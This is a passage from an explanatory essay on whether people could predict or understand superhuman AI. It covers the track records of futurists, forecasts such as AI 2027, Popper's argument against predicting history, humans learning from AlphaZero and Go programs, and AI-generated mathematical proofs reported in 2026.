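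Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a different reading of the record, in which growth has sped up continuously as the economy got larger, much as in Kremer's model. Both readings depend on rough guesses, because there are no economic records from the Stone Age. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one of the modelers conceded that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or on the slower growth of recent decades.

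The figures are more useful for showing how much change one person had to absorb. Over 50 years, the foragers' economy grew by about one part in 7,000, the farmers' grew by about 4 percent, and the industrial economy grows tenfold. If output doubled every month, it would grow tenfold in a little over three months, and people would have that long, rather than half a century, to get used to changes on the scale of cars, antibiotics and computers. Much of the growth might be more of the same, since output can grow tenfold without anything new to understand. But even a person who could learn each new thing might never catch up.

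### Two visitors to the present

Suppose a woman who gathered wild grain 15,000 years ago and the Benjamin Franklin of 1750 arrived together in a modern city.

The woman would have predicted almost none of what she saw. Her grandmother had lived much as she did, so her best forecast was that her grandchildren would too. Such forecasts were right for a very long time. She could also have correctly predicted that people would keep raising children, falling ill and envying their neighbors.

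Franklin did somewhat better. In a 1780 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, he imagined that in a thousand years people might be able to cure every disease, even old age, make heavy loads weightless so they were easy to move, and double farm output with less labor. He was right about what people would want from technology, but farmers more than doubled their output within two centuries, and cargo planes now lift heavy loads without making them weightless.

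People from the past could understand an explanation of the present much more easily than they could have predicted it. Franklin experimented with electricity in the 1740s and introduced the terms "positive" and "negative" for charge, so a teacher could start from what he knew. Radio and computer chips would take longer to explain because they rely on physics developed after his time, but teenagers learn the basics. Much of the rest of modern life, such as newspapers and debt, would already be familiar to him.

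The woman would have to learn what writing, money and governments are before most explanations made sense. There is some evidence that she could. In 1984 nine Pintupi people, who had lived by hunting and gathering in Australia's Gibson Desert, met relatives from a settlement and moved there. They had never lived in a town or used money. Three of the brothers in the group became painters whose work sells internationally. The woman would have a harder time, because the Pintupi family had relatives who could explain their new surroundings in their own language, and nobody alive speaks hers.

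Both visitors could imagine what much of modern life feels like, because hunger, boredom and affection probably feel much as they did. The woman might struggle to imagine living among strangers, since a commuter passes more of them in an hour than she met in her life. She could learn what that is like by riding a commuter train, but nobody could learn in the same way what it is like to be a mind that splits in two and merges again.

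It is harder to say whether they could judge the present. Franklin owned enslaved people in 1750, but in 1790 he signed a petition asking Congress to act against slavery. He would therefore have judged a country that had abolished slavery differently in 1750 than in 1790. But he changed his mind for reasons that people today can follow, so they could at least argue with him. The woman might admire the food and the number of children who survive, and be appalled at how little people share. Piyiti, one of the nine Pintupi, went back to the desert in 1986, and there is no reason to think he left because he failed to understand the town.

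The woman could have predicted almost none of the changes that farming and industry brought, and Franklin could have predicted only some of them, but neither farming nor industry made the modern world impossible to explain. This gives some support to the view that new technology alone does not make a world incomprehensible.

### How well long-range forecasts have done

One letter is weak evidence of how well people can predict the future, since people remember the letters that turned out well. A fairer test is to grade every forecast someone made. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reports such a test in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. It covers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right.

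Arb Research, which Karnofsky hired, collected 475 files covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction and ignored the fiction. Its graders marked each prediction about technology as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time span. The hit rates exclude ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

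| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions included a safe one, that nobody would have invented time travel.

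Karnofsky called Asimov's record quite impressive and the three writers' combined record "mediocre" but not hopeless. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. If ambiguous predictions count as failures, the success rates fall to 35 percent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein.

Grading rules make an even bigger difference to how accurate the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil appear. Kurzweil, an inventor, did most to popularize the singularity after Vinge. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 86 percent, correct or essentially correct. Outside volunteers found about as many false as true. A stricter reader, who gave no credit for a prediction unless every part held up, judged only 10 to 20 percent correct.

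Some of this disagreement is about language. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reported the volunteers' results, pointed out that Kurzweil and his graders divided the text into predictions differently. They might also disagree about whether a sentence like "students use computers" means all students, most students or a few.

Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements from Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they classed 12 percent as true, 12 percent as weakly true, 15 percent as weakly false and 52 percent as false, and could not decide about the rest. The worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include convincing three-dimensional images. The prediction that graders found most accurate was that society would still have an underclass. His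 prediction that most meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 but came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic, which had nothing to do with his reasoning.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was among the most respected works of professional futurism. A 2002 paper judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky instead took the 45 percent figure to show that people can be far too sure of themselves and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

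Both can be correct, but a hit rate near one half means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each looking only a year ahead, and 33 of them (48 percent) fully succeeded. Clarke's rate was almost the same for forecasts looking 30 years or more ahead. Forecasters choose what to forecast, and few publish what everyone expects, so the similar rates don't show that 2040 is as easy to foresee as next year.

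In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that avoided this problem and found none that he trusted. Old forecasts were often too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time.

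Some forecasts he lists were precise. One, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Anyone who had planned around that forecast would have been well prepared, even though a grader could call it wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these faults by asking experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with chance. Their accuracy declined toward chance on forecasts five years ahead, and people sometimes cite his work for this claim, but Muehlhauser notes that the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard it. In 2023, after the 25-year forecasts had come due, Tetlock and colleagues reported that specialists had beaten well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting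 changes to borders. The things that stay predictable for decades tend to be those that change slowly.

### Forecasts of superhuman machines

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and by December 2026 no AI was better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which left four years for the forecast to come true. Even then, how well it did will depend on what counts as greater than human, and on whether "surprised" meant that he gave the other dates one chance in five or one in fifty. Still, he made the forecast before most people had used the web, and it has done better than many by remaining plausible 33 years later.

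Some famous AI forecasts have also failed badly. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, beginning with the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Its organizers hoped ten researchers could make a significant advance on machine intelligence in one summer.

The most closely tracked recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened in the first nine months. For each measure, the group calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65 percent.

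OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The 65 percent figure is an average across categories. Counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75 percent, because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

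In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they had by then dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those mid-2025 test scores. The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario's account of mid-2026 as more of a miss. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects and made computing power a top priority, but neither seemed to have happened.

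Three months later the group reversed its view that reality was behind the scenario. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

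Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues the opposite case using figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. By those figures, the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do, and the gap is widening.

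After 20 months, informed people disagree about whether reality is ahead of the scenario or far behind it. They are judging only the approach to superintelligence, which is the part people can measure. The August model's failure is a small sign of what Vinge expected, since it came just when machines had begun to speed up the research. But the surprise was about pace, and within days the forecasters could say what had surprised them and revise their numbers.

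### Popper's argument

Some failures of prediction may be unavoidable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can foresee the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods what science will discover.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

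The argument depends on its second step. To predict a discovery in full, a forecaster has to say what it is and why it is true, and anyone who can do that has already made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

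Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do, without knowing its content. In early 2020 doctors could predict that a vaccine would save many people from Covid before anyone knew which vaccine would work. Asimov likewise described what people would do with the phone's screen without explaining how engineers would build it. Popper's conclusion holds for detailed histories of the future, but it doesn't rule out identifying physical limits or forecasting what people will want.

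The argument gets stronger as discovery speeds up, because a forecast is harder to make when more new knowledge will arrive before its date. The woman who gathered grain could see 50 years ahead because almost no new knowledge would arrive in that time. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, predicting next year could be as hard as predicting 2026 was in 1926. This is a good reason to accept Vinge's claim as a claim about prediction.

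But Popper applied the same reasoning to machines, saying that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can foresee its own future results. A superintelligence might predict what human scientists will find next, but not what it will find itself. People and superintelligences would share this limit, so it is no evidence that people would be unable to understand the machines' discoveries once they were made.

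Popper also distinguished "technological prediction" from "prophecy". A technological prediction is about what will happen if people act in a certain way, for example that a shelter will survive a typhoon if they brace its north wall. A prophecy is about an event they cannot prevent. The philosopher Mark Silcox applies the distinction in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. He observes that many writers treat the singularity as the natural outcome of broad patterns in human history, which is the kind of claim Popper attacked. But the singularity would also be something people build, which makes it a subject for technological prediction. Silcox places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two, because believers regard the singularity as both a product of human ingenuity and a sign of permanent limits on human reason.

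Silcox examines fiction by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling and concludes that imagining life among superior AIs requires even more skepticism than Popper had about how well people understand their own history. That skepticism seems right for forecasts that rely on a historical pattern alone. Hanson's growth modes are trends, and Popper warned that a trend is not a law and can change within a decade after lasting for thousands of years. The skepticism is less persuasive against forecasts that rely on a mechanism. Binder's input-output tables could be wrong in many ways, but they do not depend on history having a direction.

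### Changes made by minds like ours

All the evidence from past transformations is limited in the same way, because people with brains much like everyone else's invented the plow, the steam engine and the computer, and people lived with the results. Whoever understood an invention could explain it to others, who could explain it in turn. That is why a teacher could explain a phone to Franklin by starting from his own experiments. If a machine made a discovery that no person ever grasped, only the machine could start that chain of explanation.

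The time people needed to learn new technologies also limited how fast the past could change. A factory could not use a new loom until somebody had learned to run it, and a new medicine did no good until doctors knew when to prescribe it. A technology could therefore spread widely only if ordinary people could learn enough to use it. Machines that build and operate other machines would not have that limit, so the fact that people have always kept up so far is less reassuring than it seems.

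Animals come closer to the situation Vinge had in mind. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Much greater minds had remade the horses' world, and horses could no more understand a tractor than they could a plow. If Hanson is right that understanding another mind depends on abstract thought, horses lacked the one ability that might have helped them. History contains no case of creatures capable of abstract thought having to live in a world made by far greater minds.

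## Tests of whether people can follow superhuman machines

People have lived for years with machines that outperform everyone at a single task. Chess and Go players study programs they cannot beat, and since October 2026 mathematicians have been reading machine-written proofs of problems that had gone unsolved for decades. These cases are mostly evidence about whether anyone could explain a greater mind's ideas to us.

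The evidence varies in quality. In one experiment, researchers taught a machine's ideas to people and measured the result. Other researchers analyzed records of Go games, which cover seven decades of play but can't show why a player chose a move. For mathematics, the only evidence is what specialists wrote as they worked through the proofs. Observing one clear case is enough to show that people can understand some machine discoveries, but observation can't show what share of them people could understand.

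### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess from only the rules by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it may have learned ideas that no player had thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such ideas inside the program and teach them to people.

Finding them was hard because AlphaZero has no words for what it knows. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that a position contains more of the concept the farther it lies in that direction. To find a direction, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's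 numbers t moves into the better and the worse line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v·z⁺ₜ > v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a v represents something that the better plan has and the worse one lacks. It might be a familiar idea, such as keeping the king safe, or one without a name.

The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's own games and from games between strong humans. They counted a concept as new if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in the numbers for AlphaZero's games than from patterns in those for the human games.

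They also checked whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. They kept the concept only if the weaker version learned more from the illustrative positions than from random ones.

Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the human pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title of some kind. Each solved a set of puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The journal version of the study, by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), describes it as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

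The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to an odd type of puzzle. It could also have been luck. If the lesson did nothing and each player was as likely to do worse as better the second time, all four would still improve about once in 16 tries.

Because of the teachability filter, the grandmasters never saw ideas that a weaker program could not learn, so the experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. It suggests only that they can acquire some of it, even some ideas that are rare in human play.

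It is also unclear how well the players understood what they had learned, because they saw moves and continuations without the reasons for them. They may have learned to recognize a pattern without being able to explain it. However, grandmasters are unusually good at working out why a pattern works, and once one of them has done so, other players can learn it in the ordinary way.

### What happened to human Go

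In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Within a few years anyone could download a superhuman Go program. These programs list candidate moves and estimate the chance of winning after each, so professionals could compare their own choices with a stronger player's at any point in a game.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to grade moves from every decade by the same standard. For each position, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference between the two estimates meant a better human decision.

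Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break from traditional strategies.

The sample is very large, and the timing fits, but nobody assigned some professionals to study with AI and others to study without it. A program also judged the moves, so a player who had memorized the openings that a similar program plays most often would score well even without understanding them. Novel moves do not rule this out, because a move that no human had played before may have been copied from a program.

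A later study gives mixed evidence. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of an AI Go program. Younger players improved more, as one would expect if the software was responsible, since they probably took it up more eagerly. But the gains were largest early in the game. Early positions are the most uncertain, so players had the most to learn there. These positions also recur from game to game, so memory helps most with them. By move 150, the position is almost certainly one nobody has seen before, and players have to rely on judgment.

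An attack on Go programs gives clearer evidence that people can understand a machine's idea. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program, and it found that KataGo could overlook a threat to a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attack and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help. He had to carry it out in positions he could not have memorized, so he understood it well enough to adapt it. The games also show that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can understand.

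Go players have learned from machines, but top professionals still lose to the best programs in ordinary games and are often unsure why a program chooses one of two reasonable moves over the other. They can cite the program's estimate that the move raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, but that does little to explain why the move is better.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Mathematics is a more demanding test, because a mathematician is expected to know why a result is true. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved 372 open problems. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch noted in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts.

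Outsiders have got furthest with a result on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n grids. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be split into a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller grids, so the saving repeats at every scale and the total grows only as about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any such method can approach. Decades of work had brought the best known value down to about 2.371, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

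The model's proof was 13 pages long and showed that fast methods must exist without writing one out. Several outsiders then rebuilt it:

- Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a self-contained proof that constructs the method explicitly. It is dated October 30, less than four weeks after the release.
- Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the argument by removing one of its more abstract tools. They also extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.
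- Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, streamlined the proof, identified the main technical breakthrough and traced its connections to earlier work.
- *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the argument can bring the exponent below 9/4.

These papers are much better evidence of understanding than a mathematician's statement that a proof makes sense. A person who could only follow the steps would not know which tool was safe to remove. Proving that a set of ingredients can do no better requires knowing what each one contributes. These readers changed the process and it still worked, so they were not in the position of Searle's man with the rule book.

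The new proof was perhaps easier to absorb because specialists already knew much of it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October release, traces the familiar parts to a Fourier-transform technique by Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans, older work by Strassen, and a standard way of counting sequences by how often each symbol occurs. The new part was a way to separate calculations that share some of their data.

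A second paper, on November 24, proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can achieve a lower one. The paper is 111 pages long, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The argument starts with networks that sort a list and compare neighboring items to find repeats. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an exponent below 9/4 would supply identities for compressing many such networks into one, and that the proof derives a contradiction from that possibility.

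While reading this paper, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed a result that OpenAI had not announced. One intermediate step shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a result of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir called the text lengthy and hard to follow, and said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the step's importance before publication, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

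Zamir and Williams noticed a step in a machine's proof that its publishers may have missed. This is an encouraging sign about human readers, but it also shows how much people can overlook in a long public document. If the two had not read the proof that week, the step might have gone unnoticed for months.

### The permanent and the determinant

Another result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that differ only in their signs. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each formula has more than six billion products. A shortcut computes the determinant at that size with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. Computer scientists write a form of this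 conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic's model proved it on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI's did so later the same day. Anthropic's version shows that a calculation of the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs at least about

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c > 0.

A polynomial method takes n^k = 2^(k·log n) steps for some fixed k, as in n⁵ or n⁵⁰. For any k, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n, so no polynomial method can work for every size of grid.

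When the 70-page paper was released, no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to a notice in Anthropic's own files quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A day later, Fortnow explained the result and outlined the proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases, using a variant of a theory by Strassen. One case compares the ranks of matrices, and the other uses diagonalization.

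Diagonalization dates from the 19th century. Given any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, one can use it to build a sequence not on the list by making the new sequence differ from the first in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on. Fortnow had published a survey of the technique's uses in 2000, so he recognized it at once.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recognized it too, and called it the oldest trick in the book. But he prefaced his description with "From what little I understand so far". Earlier researchers had proved that certain families of techniques cannot settle questions like this one. Aaronson could see how diagonalization might avoid one of those obstacles. He thought there was probably an explanation of how the proofs avoid another, but he couldn't yet give it.

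After a day, two leading specialists understood what the theorem meant and the broad outline of its proof, but not yet why this attempt had succeeded where so many others had failed. That is fairly normal after so little time with a hard proof. It would be more worrying if they still didn't understand why it had succeeded in 2030.

### A counterexample in five pages

On December 2, Anthropic published a much shorter proof, which settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. An operator turns each list into another in a way that respects addition and scaling and never stretches a list by more than a fixed factor. One simple operator moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It turns any list that begins with zero into another that begins with zero, so these lists form an invariant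 subspace, a smaller space that the operator never leads out of.

The question was whether every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero list alone and the whole space. The answer is yes in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as entries. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without such subspaces in some stranger infinite spaces, but the most natural infinite case remained open.

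Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains how the model built an operator with no invariant subspace. It began with operators on larger and larger finite spaces, joined copies of the same block with very small disturbances, and took the limit. It then assumed that the resulting operator had an invariant subspace and derived a contradiction. The model had read an earlier construction by OpenAI's model for an easier problem, and the paper credits it.

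Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and worked with the model to improve the writing. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), none of the outside mathematicians who commented in the first few hours said they had checked the argument. The evidence that people understand this proof therefore comes mostly from its publisher. But any specialist can test a five-page argument in a weekend, and the history of the problem suggests that they will do so quickly. When Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced the opposite answer in 2013, someone found a gap in their proof within days, and they withdrew it.

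In 2023 Enflo posted a paper in which he argued that every operator of this kind has an invariant subspace. The counterexample means that his argument must contain a mistake, but CafeF points out that the model's paper doesn't show where it is.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

All three results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, although the Lean code does not cover every statement in the papers. An author writes each step of an argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether the step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to all contain the same bug. A proof that passes is more certain than most proofs in journals.

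But the kernel does not check whether the statement in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind, so a person has to compare them. The files for the invariant subspace proof list small differences between the code and the paper, including a different kind of limit and an extra factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition in the formal statement and found that it matches the famous problem. Three separate checking programs also accepted the proof.

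People can therefore rely on a proof they haven't read if they understand the question, which is usually much shorter than the answer. This is useful only for questions that someone can state exactly, which excludes questions such as whether a new pension system is fair.

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that when he was a new graduate student in 1985, his adviser asked him to read a handwritten proof. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked everything. When he started to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He understood the theorem only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. A human wrote the original proof, so the gap between checking and understanding isn't limited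 to proofs written by machines.

Machines can make the gap much wider, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of this 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organization that develops Lean expressed full confidence in it the next day. Reading the code at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years.

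Even Alpöge, the proof's human author, only partly followed it. He said that the AI often "outpaced" him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

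Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that on November 25, researchers at Anthropic and an AI agent published a compact version of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same pace would take about five months, though each line is denser. By then, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but one central part of its reasoning still depended on the code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some of the field's most honored mathematicians were starting to understand the argument.

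The original length was therefore a poor guide to how difficult the ideas were, since most of the 17 million lines were there because nobody had tidied up. If the missing part of Rubinstein's guide needs only ordinary hard work, people will come to understand the Riemann proof late, as they did the matrix result. If specialists keep failing to put that part into words, the proof will be the best example so far of a truth that machines can prove but people can't explain.

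Machines can also help explain proofs. Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude to rewrite an OpenAI proof of another famous conjecture and got a clearer version. He also recommends asking an AI for help when a reader is stuck on one step. This changes the comparison with a patient person who has only a notebook, because the reader can now ask questions. The kernel doesn't check the AI's explanations, though, so a reader who gets a readable but misleading account of a correct proof may never find out.

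Human effort is the tighter limit. Several specialists spent weeks on the short October proof about matrices. If each of the 722 manuscripts took one specialist two months, the whole release would take about 120 working years, or a year of full-time work for 120 mathematicians. If a release of that size came out every week, keeping up would take more than 6,000 full-time readers. In October OpenAI announced that it would give $5 million to help mathematicians study results like these, enough to pay a few dozen of them for a year.

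### Why these were favorable tests

People had chosen nearly all the problems. Valiant posed his conjecture in terms other computer scientists understood, and thousands of them had spent 47 years learning what made it hard, which prepared them to understand the answer when it came. A superintelligence that pursued its own questions might answer ones that nobody else had asked, and its readers would have to learn why a question mattered before they could start on the proof.

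The machines had also learned from human mathematics. They wrote in its notation, cited its papers and reused its techniques, which is why Fortnow and Aaronson could recognize so much after one day. AlphaZero is a better test in this respect because it learned nothing from people. Its example suggests that people can still learn ideas from outside the human tradition, although only the teachable ideas had a chance to be learned.

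The evidence is also limited to problems the machine solved. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's model solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, so it received more than 3,700. The failures aren't evidence that the remaining answers are beyond people, since the model didn't find them either. They do show that the model was working near the limit of its ability, on problems just out of reach for the best humans. A superintelligence would by definition be much further ahead of people, so results from this model are weak evidence about whether people could follow one.

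The readers were also a select group, because people who understand a proof write about it and those who give up usually say nothing. Fortnow is an exception who names several human proofs that he stopped trying to understand fully. Most people could not have followed the permanent problem even when only humans were working on it, so their position hasn't changed much. They rely on specialists, and it is unclear whether there will always be specialists who can follow the work.

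Games and proofs are also convenient because anyone can tell when the machine is right, and people soon find out when they have misunderstood it. A player who adopts a program's idea wins more games, and a mathematician who misunderstands a step finds that the rewritten proof no longer works. By contrast, a minister who misunderstood a machine's reasons for closing a port might not find out for ten years, if at all.

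The same events were much harder to predict than to explain. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Gasarch wrote that in January 2026 he thought the conjecture that Fortnow later asked Claude to write up was still 10 to 20 years from a proof, but the proof appeared that autumn. According to The New Indian Express, Tao suggested in October that nobody should expect a solution to the Riemann hypothesis before 2050. A solution appeared the next month. The surprise of people who know the subject this well is good evidence that experts stop being able to predict results while they can still explain them.

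The cases so far are only modest evidence for universality in explanation, since the oldest of these proofs has been public for just two months and none came from a mind far beyond ours. A short proof would be a better test than a long one, because readers can fail to follow a long proof simply because of its length. A ten-page machine proof that every specialist could check, but none could explain after years of work with the best AI tutors, would be strong evidence against universality.

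## How far AI systems act independently and change the physical world

The models that produced those proofs worked on problems people had given them, and people decided when to publish the results. The environment route needs AIs that act independently and have the physical means and some reason to remake the world. By late 2026, AIs needed much less direction than a year earlier, at least when writing software and doing AI research, but they still depended on people for almost everything physical.

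### How much AIs do without step-by-step direction

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where humans play no part. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts this as the AI leading the task.

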